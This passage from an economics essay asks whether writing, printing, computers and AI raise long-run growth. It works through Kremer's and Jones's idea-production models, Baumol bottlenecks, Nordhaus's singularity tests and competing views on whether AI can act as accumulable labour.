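The figure of 0.32 implies that each 1% rise in ideas requires 3.1% more researchers, slightly more than the 3% that the rise can support, so e is just below zero and growth should fade. But it would fade too slowly to give the level-only result much support. The stock of ideas would have to grow 256-fold before the growth rate halved, and it grew far less than that under farming. Land's share may also be much lower than a third once capital is counted. Kremer's illustrative figure in that case is a tenth, which makes the loop far stronger. And an estimate from American research since the 1930s may be a poor guide to farmers who improved their ploughs by trial and error.

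The loop did end, and Kremer's explanation is that population growth rises with income among poor people but falls with income among richer ones, because their time becomes more valuable and they invest more in each child's education. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per head rises and eventually passes the point where families shrink. After that, better technology no longer leads to more people, and Jones's formula applies. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI that can substitute for workers could restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more machines, much as more grain once fed more farmers.

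### Which assumptions fit which period

Technology limited population both when people invented writing and in Gutenberg's time. The level-effect argument fails for these two technologies, because a real rise in d should have raised the growth rate and kept it higher. There must be another reason why neither technology began a growth mode, and the equations suggest two.

One is that d may not have risen much. Kremer notes that a society can benefit from inventions made elsewhere even if they take a very long time to arrive. Traders, migrants and craftsmen carried techniques before anyone wrote them down, so writing and print may mostly have sped up the arrival of techniques that would have spread anyway.

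The other is that the gain may appear in the record as something else. Doubling d only doubles the growth rate, which is far too little for a new growth mode. In Kremer's model, though, it also halves the wait for takeoff. If writing or print did that, its largest effect was an earlier Industrial Revolution, and historians would see one acceleration and have no reason to credit it to a technology centuries or millennia old.

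The telegraph arrived while the loop was weakening. In Kremer's data, world population growth rose from about 0.4% a year after 1850 to 0.8% by the end of the century. Erdil and Besiroglu cite work by Tom Davidson that dates the end of accelerating growth to around 1900. So for some fifty years after the telegraph arrived, cheaper access could have fed back into population. But income per head was already climbing, so part of any gain raised living standards instead of adding to the number of inventors.

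Jones's assumptions fit the computer era well. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and was falling by the 1980s, and richer countries no longer had more children as technology improved. The effect of a single improvement in access on growth should have faded, perhaps within a couple of decades. But computers kept improving, and a steadily rising d should have kept growth higher for as long as that lasted. The measured fall in American research productivity, more than 5% a year, already includes whatever help researchers got from computers. Either that help was small, or research productivity would have fallen even faster without it.

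## The view that tasks left unimproved hold back the whole economy

Jones's formula is about people who look for new ideas. Most people do other work, such as growing food, building houses or nursing the sick, and an invention that makes information cheap can leave most of that work as slow as it was. If the economy needs all of these tasks, the ones that improve slowly will eventually limit its growth. Economists call this limit a Baumol bottleneck, after William Baumol. It may be another reason the four technologies added so little to growth.

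### Baumol's argument

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) sought to explain why the cost of running American cities kept rising. He divided work into two types. In manufacturing, labour is only a means to the product. People buying an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into it, so firms can keep cutting those hours. In teaching or live music, the labour is much of what the customer pays for. Five horn players need two and a half hours of labour to perform a half-hour quintet, and audiences would not welcome a shorter performance of it.

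His model therefore has two sectors. In the slow sector an hour's work always yields the same output. In the fast sector output per hour grows at a steady rate, r. Labour is the only cost, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Wages rise in both sectors as the fast one becomes more productive, since workers would otherwise move. An hour of teaching costs more every year although it delivers no more than before, while the cost of a manufactured good stays the same.
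2. If buyers cut back on the slow sector's output in proportion to its rising price, each sector keeps its share of spending, and the slow sector's output dwindles relative to the fast one's. Baumol thought that handmade furniture and stately homes were going this way.
3. If buyers instead want the two outputs in the same proportion as before, a growing share of workers, and of spending, has to move to the slow sector.
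4. The economy's growth rate then falls towards zero. At time t it is r / (1 + K × e^(rt)), where K is the number of workers in the slow sector at the start for each worker in the fast one.

Suppose that half of all workers start in each sector, the workforce stays the same size, and productivity in the fast sector grows at 4% a year. The economy grows at 2% a year at first, about 0.5% after fifty years and 0.07% after a century. By then 98% of workers are in the slow sector, though productivity in the fast sector is still growing at 4% a year.

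The slowdown in the fourth step depends on the third, because it happens only if buyers won't accept less of the slow sector's output. Baumol thought this was true of education and much of what city governments provide. He did not expect information technology to help much, and noted that closed-circuit television in classrooms and computers in medicine did not remove the need for teachers and doctors. But he granted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with a spectacular gain in productivity, so a new product that serves the same purpose can remove a bottleneck.

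American data show Baumol's pattern only weakly. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2006) used industry figures for 1948 to 2001 and found that industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and falling relative output, and that their growing share of the economy had lowered overall productivity growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) repeated the analysis on 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929 and found a loss of only about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Munoz et al. also find that workers moved into slow-improving sectors, relative prices rose there and overall productivity growth fell. But wages in those sectors did not keep up as Baumol had assumed, and the sectors seem to have absorbed workers whom the rest of the economy didn't need.

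### What a thousandfold gain is worth

The same reasoning applies to information if one splits the economy's work into information tasks, such as recording, copying, sending and calculating, and all other tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one type of task can replace the other. When σ is above 1, more of one type can largely make up for a lack of the other, but when it is below 1, the economy needs both and the scarce type limits total output.

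Let q be the share of spending that goes to information tasks at the start. If people become m times as productive at those tasks and no better at anything else, output is multiplied by:

[(1 − q) + q × m^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

(At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the right answer there is m^q.)

If information tasks make up 10% of the economy, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and those tasks become a thousand times more productive, both exponents are −1 and output is multiplied by 1 / (0.9 + 0.1/1000), or 1.11. The economy becomes about 11% richer. Further improvement would add almost nothing, because the other 90% of the work is still done at the old speed.

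Most of the gain also comes early. The first doubling of productivity raises output by 5.3%, and a tenfold gain raises it by 9.9%. A further hundredfold gain, for a thousandfold in total, adds little more than one percentage point. Information's share of spending falls from 10% to about 1% after the tenfold gain and to about 0.01% after the thousandfold one. Each further improvement therefore applies to a smaller share of spending, which is Baumol's mechanism.

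The table gives the factor by which output rises after a thousandfold gain, for different shares and elasticities.

| Information's share of spending at the start | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.50 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.00 | 16.6 | 31.6 |

At a share of 2%, the elasticity hardly matters, because even the best case is a gain of 15%. At a share of a third or a half, the gain depends almost entirely on the elasticity. The doubling at a 50% share and an elasticity of 0.5 is within a fraction of a percent of the most that improving information tasks alone could achieve.

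With an elasticity of 1, improvement in information tasks also raises the economy's growth rate for as long as the improvement lasts, whereas with an elasticity below 1, even endless improvement has only a level effect. Suppose information productivity rises by 15% a year, a thousandfold gain in about fifty years, and information tasks start with a 10% share. With an elasticity of 1, this adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth every year. With an elasticity of 0.5, it adds 1.4 points at first but only about 0.15 points by year 17.

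### How large the information share is

By the narrowest measures, computing makes up a small share of the modern American economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti put software at about 2% of output. They also report that the share of private business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com years of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. An elasticity below 1 predicts this falling share, which is one possible explanation for the weak productivity growth of much of the computer age.

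A broader measure also counts the people who do the information work. Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of all labour income, or about a third of the economy, pays for cognitive tasks that a remote worker could do at a computer. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good software makes the country about 2% richer on the narrow measure, while infinitely good cognitive work makes it 50% richer on the broad one. Much of the disagreement about how much information technology can raise growth is therefore about how much of the economy's work it takes over.

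Nobody can calculate such a share for Uruk or fifteenth-century Mainz. But if scribes, clerks and messengers did 2% of the work in a farming society, free copying and instant delivery would have raised its output by about 2% at the same elasticity. By Kremer's figures, the land could then have fed some 6% more people, far too few to notice in the rough population estimates available. Producing food took up most of such a society's work, so by the same arithmetic better farming could have raised output far more.

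Spending shares measure what people pay for information, but people often benefit from knowledge they did not pay for. A farmer who hears about a better plough may copy it for free, and so may his neighbours. If a cheap book leads to enough copying like this, its effect on output can be many times what readers spent on it, and the formula will understate the effect of printing. Jones and Tonetti assume perfectly competitive markets in order to infer a task's importance from its cost, and that assumption suits software sales better than the spread of ideas.

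### Nordhaus's tests

The elasticity also determines whether information technology could make growth accelerate without limit. In the 2017 revision of a 2015 paper, Nordhaus modelled an economy that combines slow-growing labour with fast-improving information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity between them is below 1, information capital's share of income shrinks towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing. At 1, growth settles at a constant rate. Above 1, information capital's share approaches 100%, and because the economy produces that capital itself, growth keeps speeding up. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital productivity rising 10% a year, the growth rate exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years.

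Changes in consumer spending alone could not produce this result. Even if consumers shifted their spending strongly towards information products, growth would rise no higher than the rate at which those products improve.

Nordhaus then looked for signs of the accelerating case in American data.

| Sign of approaching acceleration | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and the data cannot show on which side | Ambiguous |
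| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then a slowdown | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Capital fell slowly relative to output from 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Weakly positive |
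| Rapid productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | No broad speed-up in industries that use information technology | Negative |

He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth reached that rate once capital took about 80% of income. Extending the trend in capital's share gave a date around 2100, while extending the trend in information capital gave one more than a century away.

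Those dates are weak evidence. A straight line drawn through the early years of an accelerating process will always give a date that is too late, and Nordhaus called his own projection "a primitive exercise". Capital's share may also have risen for reasons unrelated to computers, such as housing. His data end in the mid-2010s, before today's language models. The negative results on productivity are stronger evidence about the computer's effect. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet productivity growth in the second half of that period was slower than in the 1950s.

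### Bottlenecks inside research

Research also consists of tasks, so the same limit can apply to the discovery of ideas. A plant breeder has to read what others have found, choose what to try, learn to make the crosses, wait for the crop to grow and test whether the result holds up elsewhere. Better access to knowledge speeds up the reading, but it doesn't shorten the growing season, and it supplies little of the tacit skill that people get from practice and can't fully put into words.

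Suppose that finding out what others know takes up a tenth of the work of discovery, and that the elasticity is again 0.5. Completely free access then raises the output of ideas by about 11%, whereas in the examples built on Jones's equation it doubled. If the other numbers in those examples stay the same, the long-run stock of ideas ends up about 23% larger instead of four times as large. In the Malthusian version, growth rises from 0.077% a year to 0.086%, and the takeoff comes about 150 years sooner instead of 780. The 10% is only an illustration, but it shows how writing and printing could have had little effect on the growth rate even when a larger population meant more inventors.

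Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out in 2019 what happens when machines gradually take over research tasks. The economist Matt Clancy explains their result with a parable in *What if we could automate invention?* In the parable, technology advances in steps, and each step takes twice as many hours of inventors' work as the last. The number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, so it doubles every century, and technology advances one step in that time.

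Suppose machines take over 2.3% of the remaining research tasks every year. Every task is essential, so the tasks that only people can do limit how fast technology advances. The people whom machines displace can move to those tasks, so the labour available for each one grows by 3% a year, 0.7% from population growth and 2.3% from displacement. That labour doubles in about 23 years, and technology advances one step in that time, whether machines do 1% of the research or 99%.

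In the parable, automation raises the growth rate only if it keeps reaching new tasks, in which case technology climbs a step every 23 years instead of every century. If a machine took over a fifth of all research tasks and then stopped, the labour on each remaining task would rise by 25%. Technology would end up about 32 years ahead of where it would have been, but it would still climb one step a century. Printing looks more like this one-time gain, since it took over the copying of texts and left the rest of research to people. Computers have taken over one research task after another, including typesetting, statistics and searching the literature, yet Clancy notes that overall growth was steady or slowing throughout. In the parable, growth would follow that pattern if machines took over new tasks no faster than before.

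The result changes if machines can do all the research, since a growing economy can build more of them. If each step lets the economy build ten times as many machines, and the next step takes twice as much work, the next step takes a fifth as long. A step that takes a century is followed by one that takes twenty years, then four, then less than one.

How much the tasks left to people slow research also depends on whether automated work can replace them. Clancy's example is a machine that analyses data but cannot run experiments. If more analysis can replace many of the experiments, growth could accelerate as though the machine did everything. Clancy doubts that most research tasks can be replaced this way. Some of the tasks left to people may be less physical than experiments. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people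 still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti have quantified the bottleneck for the whole American economy. In their model every task is a weak link, meaning output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. People or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when they become cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. In the studies they cite, most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model that elasticity has to be higher than the one between tasks.

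In a hypothetical case where firms stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, but the machines already in use kept improving, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 disappears. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs, but that advantage matters less and less if machines keep doing only the same tasks.

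This bears on the four technologies because a press that prints ever more cheaply is only getting better at a task that machines already do. However, the estimate depends on when firms automated each task, and Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool classify the tasks, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as the tool estimated, the machines' minimum advantage in the private business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The direction of the finding is plausible, but the 87% figure is very sensitive to these classifications.

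In two projections, machines take over tasks in the production of both goods and ideas. If the pace matches the past record of private business, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth is near 10% a year by 2040. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones raises that 10% growth figure to 13%.

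Growth after that depends on the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually drops to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, and in the computer-like case this happens before 2060. On the slower path, the two cases look the same for about 75 years.

In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Whether growth settles down then depends on how strongly extra ideas and output feed back into finding more ideas. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with one number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. Based on the private business record, it is 0.95. That implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run, which would double the economy in under four years. Even the cautious version of their model therefore contains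 a new growth mode, but the economy approaches it extremely slowly, and it lies far beyond any date they report. The long-run growth rate is also very sensitive to the feedback, since a value of 0.9 would give 9%.

### Whether the bottleneck lasts

Some economists doubt that the elasticity is so low. Except for equipment since 2000, Nordhaus found the elasticity between capital and labour close to 1, and possibly above 1 for information capital. The doubters can also point to the well-known stability of capital's share of American business income, which was 35% in 1950 and 33% in both 1975 and 2000 by Jones and Tonetti's figures. Machines improved enormously over those years, so their share should have shrunk if the elasticity were fixed well below 1.

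Jones and Tonetti can explain this without raising their elasticity. Better machines pushed capital's share of income down, while firms kept giving machines new tasks, which pushed it back up. When Jones and Tonetti hold automation at its 1950 level, capital's share falls to almost nothing by 2023, when it was actually 42%. On this reading, the long-run elasticity is close to 1 only because the set of automated tasks keeps growing. Allowing more time would then do little to increase the economic effect of writing and printing, unless they also led people to mechanise other work.

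A more direct reply is that someone might automate the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti accept this, since growth in their model explodes once no essential task needs a person. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the 2019 paper behind Clancy's parable, reaches the same result for research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes newer work by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The four older technologies could not have removed the bottleneck by automating the remaining tasks, since a printing press cannot plough a field or run an experiment.

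Critics of the slow forecasts mostly object to how the model handles those last tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks together, whereas real firms would aim their research at whichever task was holding them up. He also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers could grow with investment. And he questions the assumption that each task is done by either a person or a machine. If people use machines to do the bottleneck tasks, better machines speed up those tasks too. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them, so nobody yet knows how much they would add.

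Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because its author thinks automation will come sooner. Clancy, by contrast, suspects that the last few percent of research tasks will turn out to be harder and more important than people expect, so that full automation always seems imminent, though he isn't sure.

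## The view that AI differs because it performs cognition

People who expect AI to raise the growth rate think it can add to the workforce in a way that writing, printing and the telegraph could not. Those technologies carried knowledge to people, who then did the thinking. A book makes its readers better at their work, but it can't do the tasks that machines leave to people. A machine that does some of the thinking itself is more like an extra worker, and firms can keep buying such machines for as long as they have the money.

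### Labour that an economy can build

Economists call an input accumulable if people can get more of it by investing output in it. A country that invests more of its income ends up with more lorries but no more drivers, so lorries are accumulable and labour in a modern economy isn't.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard production function, an equation that relates output to inputs:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

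Y is output, A is total factor productivity, L is the number of workers and K is capital. If capital doubles while A and L stay the same, output rises by 23%, since 2^0.3 is about 1.23. The next doubling adds another 23% but requires twice as much new capital. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. With more machines, more also wear out each year, so replacing them eventually takes up all the investment and growth stops.

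Suppose firms can buy a machine that does whatever a worker does. They can then double labor and capital together, which doubles output. The doubled output pays for twice as much investment, so growth doesn't slow, even if nobody has another new idea.

How fast the economy grows depends on the price of the machine. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when it reaches 30% a year. In their model that happens if a machine equal to one worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy invests. By the same algebra, the growth rate at any cost c is:

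growth rate = 30% × s × (150,000 / c)^0.7

| Cost of a machine equal to one worker | Growth rate if the economy invests 20% of output |
|---|---|
| $1,500,000 | 1.2% |
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $1,500 | 151% |

These figures leave out wear. If machines lose a tenth of their value every year, ten percentage points come off each row, and only the two cheaper machines produce any growth.

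Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000, based on 2023 prices for AI chips and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, the cost is $150,000, and they agree that explosive growth would be unlikely at that price. But they also estimate that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, so about eight years of progress would bring the cost back down to $15,000. Their figure doesn't include a robot body. They mention industrial welding robots at around $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7% before subtracting depreciation. They also assume that software as efficient as the brain already exists.

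In this economy, even an ordinary invention would permanently raise the growth rate. Growth is proportional to A, which is included in the $150,000, so an invention that raised A by 5% would raise growth from 30% to 31.5%. With a fixed workforce, the same invention would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

Growth can also reinforce itself if output pays for research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that doubling research effort eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by 2^0.32. If the economy can build only capital, doubling both capital and research multiplies output by 2^(0.3 + 0.32), a 54% rise, which is too little to pay for the next doubling. If it can also build workers, the exponent is 1.32 and output grows to about 2.5 times its previous level, which is more than enough. Growth accelerates when the exponents on everything the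 economy can build add up to more than 0.68.

Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the objection that more workers don't necessarily make anyone richer. If the world's population doubled, output might double too, but output per person would not. Machine workers have to make existing people better off, which could be harder than repeating the economy on a larger scale. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that there is a lot of room to do this without any new technology, because in most countries output would have to rise enormously to give everyone the living standard of the richest residents.

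Another input could also limit growth once labour is plentiful. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could build on about a hundred times as much land as it does now and use about a thousand times as much energy. Land would therefore run short first, after output had grown about a hundredfold. At 30% a year, that would take about 18 years. This growth mode would be short, but it would contain between six and seven doublings, about as many as Hanson counts for the whole farming era.

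### Hanson's three reasons

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson also starts from the scarcity of labour, calling human time and attention the economy's one permanent shortage. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. By contrast, he thinks even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheap for manufacturing, which was less than 10% of the American economy.

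He gives three reasons why growth would speed up if machines could do most mental tasks as well as people:

1. Firms could make a capable machine in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a person. Hanson thinks this alone could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
2. The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. If most workers were computers, the cost of making workers would fall at the same speed.
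3. A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them. Hanson expects things to improve faster when more people use and study them, so computers would get better sooner.

Labour could also be accumulated under farming, because extra food supported extra people, yet the economy still took some 900 years to double. Children take many years to grow up, and land was limited. So turning output into workers isn't enough for fast growth, and the case for fast growth from AI depends heavily on Hanson's first reason, that machines are quick to make.

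His second reason depends on the "if". Computing became vastly cheaper over the decades that Nordhaus studied, but productivity growth didn't speed up, because computers did little of the economy's work. Erdil and Besiroglu describe Hanson's 2001 model, in which the economy grows at 4.3% a year until machine intelligence is widely used, and then at about 40%, roughly the rate at which computing improves.

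Hanson explains why centuries of machinery never had such an effect by picturing all tasks as a landscape. The most human tasks, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground, and the ones that machines do best are under the sea. The water rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. With each rise, some people lose work to machines, but the remaining human tasks become more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, saddle makers earned less, but machinists and car designers earned more. Hanson thinks the gain in the value of human tasks has mostly been larger than the loss of work so far.

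He expects the balance to change if machines reach a level of ability where a small further improvement would let them do a huge number of new tasks at once. This argument depends on how many tasks machines can do, and thinking matters only because so many tasks require it.

The plateau comes from Hanson's assumption that the first machines of this kind would be copies of human brains, with the same strengths and weaknesses as people. Today's AI systems are more uneven. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), engineers and economists at Google and its parent company, wrote in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* that progress in robotics had been slower than in knowledge work, although they have a commercial interest in optimism about AI. If tasks continue to vary in how hard they are to automate, machines will go on taking them over gradually, as they have for centuries.

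### Erdil and Besiroglu's reply to the historical record

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the record of past technologies is a good reason to doubt that any given new technology will raise the growth rate. Computers, electricity, cars and aeroplanes changed how people live, yet output per person in the richest countries went on growing at about 2% a year. They would apply the same reasoning to fusion power, for example, which they expect to be valuable without making growth explosive.

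They make an exception for AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do, at low cost. They argue that labour is the only main driver of growth that cannot be increased by investing output. Removing this limit would change the economy in a way that a better source of energy would not, because the economy can already invest in more energy. Almost every model of long-run growth would then give explosive growth a substantial chance. They conclude that the record of past technologies is "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth if AI reaches that point. If such AI arrives this century, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonable.

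I think the reply works as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the condition that a machine can do nearly everything. Someone who relies on the historical record can accept that such a machine would transform growth, and still treat the record as evidence about whether an information technology will ever become one. Each earlier technology took over a few tasks and left the rest to people. The reply also rests on models that economists have fitted to economies in which nobody could manufacture workers, and Erdil and Besiroglu give this as a reason for not being too confident.

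### AI as another carrier of knowledge

Farrell and colleagues would reject an earlier step in the argument, that a large model adds to the number of minds. People can perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their picture of it and form new goals. Large models, they argue, summarise and rearrange what people with those abilities have already written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Similarly, we don't count a market price as an extra worker, though it condenses what many buyers and sellers know.

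Shalizi (2025), one of the four, put this more sharply on his website. He defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind, as writing, printing and sound recording did. He counts language models among these, calling them "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

If this is right, AI would have a level effect on output, possibly a very large one, though the four authors don't draw that conclusion. A million copies of a model would all depend on the same stock of human writing, much like a million copies of an encyclopaedia. Copying the model would lower the access cost, but the gain would end once everyone could easily reach what is already known. New knowledge would still come from people, and the model doesn't increase their number.

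But L in a production function measures the work done, whether or not the worker has a mind. A firm that needs a translation gets the same output from a model trained on the work of a million translators as from one more human translator. Farrell and colleagues themselves expect large models to automate some tasks that only people could do before, and compare the knowledge workers at risk with the clerks and typists whom earlier technologies displaced.

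The argument about new knowledge is stronger, but it describes the models of early 2025. The authors saw no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't have the abilities they found missing, but they thought existing systems were very far from having them and did not expect larger models to close the gap. In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi kept the same view of language models but acknowledged that this focus plays down other important uses of AI, such as predicting how proteins fold. Those uses matter a great deal for growth, since a model can't retrieve the shape of a protein that nobody has studied.

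A technology can belong to this class and still have a large effect. The class includes markets and bureaucracies, which Farrell and colleagues describe as both causes and effects of the great social changes of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They also say that science depended on new cultural technologies such as journals, peer review and fast mail. Anyone who argues that AI will leave growth unchanged because it belongs to this class has to explain why markets and journals are exceptions.

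### AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), not to writing or print, so their argument is quite different from Farrell's. They can accept that AI will do a great deal of cognitive work and still expect its economic effects to arrive slowly.

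The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* explains that a long causal chain links what AI can do to its effects on society. Developers first have to turn a model into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of software. The language model comes first, then the AI code editor, then individuals making simple apps, and finally software tailored to each person. Each stage has its own speed limit. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

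This directly challenges Hanson's first reason. Firms may be able to copy a machine worker in seconds, but they can't reorganise a hospital that quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same point to AI that improves itself, because the limits they have in mind lie outside the AI system and better technical design wouldn't remove them. They expect slow effects even if the technology keeps advancing rapidly, so a new model that does well on tests is not evidence against their forecast.

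The argument is about timing, though, and a slow transition can still end in a faster growth rate. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what would follow the world they describe, comparing the attempt to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets their view as allowing systems that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, and objects that "normal" is the wrong word for that. If that interpretation is correct, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu mostly about dates. Electricity also took decades to spread, and output per person kept growing at its old rate. But electricity didn't remove the need for workers, so its history is better evidence of how long the adjustment takes than of the growth rate that follows.

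### A middle position

Fang, Tao and Li, in *Closer to Language than Steam*, agree with Farrell that AI belongs in the same line of technologies as writing and printing, and with Hanson that it does something those technologies couldn't. They model the output of mental work as the product of people's mental capacity, the knowledge they can reach and the effort they put in, each raised to an exponent, with the exponents adding up to 1. In this model, writing and printing increase the knowledge people can reach, while AI multiplies capacity and effort.

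With equal exponents of one third, a thousandfold increase in accessible knowledge makes mental work ten times as productive, and a thousandfold increase in both capacity and effort makes it a hundred times as productive. The larger gain is still only a level effect, because nothing in the equations lets people use the extra output to build more AI. The paper calls a change a revolution if it raises the productivity of thinking past an unspecified threshold, so a large enough gain from writing would also qualify. The paper describes AI as different in quality, but its equations show a difference in size.

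### Four hard cases

A machine that performs cognition differs from a carrier of knowledge in that one more copy produces more without one more person. A second copy of a book is useless to someone who already has the first, but a second loom makes more cloth if it can run without another weaver.

Babylonian scribes did arithmetic using clay tablets, some of which listed products and reciprocals. To divide by 8, a scribe looked up its reciprocal, which is 7½ in a system that counts in sixties, and multiplied by that. The tablets took over part of the mental work, because they stored numbers that the scribe would otherwise have had to remember. But an extra tablet did no calculation by itself, so tablets were still carriers of information.

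Printed tables of logarithms, which spread in the seventeenth century, are harder to classify. They turn multiplication into addition. To multiply 2 by 3, a reader looks up their logarithms, 0.3010 and 0.4771, adds them to get 0.7781, and finds that this is the logarithm of 6 to within rounding. Whoever calculated the table did most of the thinking once, and every later reader reused it. Laplace is supposed to have said that logarithms doubled an astronomer's life by shortening his labours. For the calculations involved, this is equivalent to doubling the number of astronomers. But the gain came only once, and another copy of the table was useless without another reader.

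The strongest counterexample to the claim that AI is new in kind is the electronic computer. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, such as those for astronomical tables or artillery. ENIAC and its successors did that work, and a second machine could double the output without another person doing calculations. By the test above, computers have performed cognition since 1945, and firms could build as many as they could pay for. Growth did not accelerate, because calculation was such a small part of the economy's work that even making it free could add little.

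Computers needed people to write out each procedure step by step, so a program, rather like a table of logarithms, stored someone's thinking for reuse. Ben-Ishai and colleagues see modern AI as a break with earlier digital technology because it can learn a task from examples, without anyone knowing how to describe the task exactly. This extends automation to work that programmers could never specify, such as recognising a face or drafting a letter, and so greatly increases the number of tasks machines can do.

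Search engines fall in between. They rank billions of pages by likely usefulness without human help, a job no team of librarians could do. But they return a list of things that other people wrote, and someone still has to read them and put them to use. More servers answer more questions only if more people ask. A language model that answers a person's questions isn't very different. But if the model carries on by itself, for instance by reading the pages, writing the report and sending it to the customer, another copy adds output without another person. So the same model can be a carrier in one firm and a worker in another, and Shalizi's description fits the first use much better than the second.

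### A difference of kind or of coverage

Computers already differ from books in that they apply knowledge as well as carry it, so this ability can't explain why AI would raise the growth rate when computers did not. The share of the economy's tasks that machines can do could explain it. Steam and electric power had already made it possible to accumulate muscle power in much the same way, and people went on to do other work.

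Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for how much output rises when a given share of tasks is automated. If machines do those tasks almost for free, people move to the rest, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output is multiplied by 1 / f², where f is the fraction of tasks left to people. Automating 1% of tasks makes the economy 2% richer, automating half makes it four times as rich, and automating 90% makes it a hundred times as rich. Spread over fifty years, these gains would add about 0.04, 2.8 and 9.6 percentage points a year to growth. The last figure would look like a new growth mode while it lasted, though formally it is a level effect. That figure also depends on a practically unlimited supply of machine workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million at most, fewer than the 165 million people in the American workforce.

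Growth can accelerate permanently only if the exponents on inputs that can be built sum to more than 0.68. Capital already contributes 0.3. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, machines would have to take over about 54% of the work that people are now paid for, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.54 is about 0.68. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks left to people would eventually hold growth back unless machines did all the work.

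If cognitive work at a computer earns half of all labour income, as Jones and Tonetti suppose, a machine that did all of it and nothing physical would bring the total to 0.65, just short of the turning point. The estimates behind these numbers are far too rough to show whether the total would fall short, but they suggest that performing all the cognition people do at a desk might not be enough without robots.

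## Whether the record could show a change in the growth rate

All the explanations so far assume that growth stayed the same after a major information technology appeared. For writing and printing, that assumption depends on population estimates for dates when hardly anyone was counting. A growth rate comes from comparing two such estimates, so an error in either makes it wrong.

### How scholars estimate ancient populations and output

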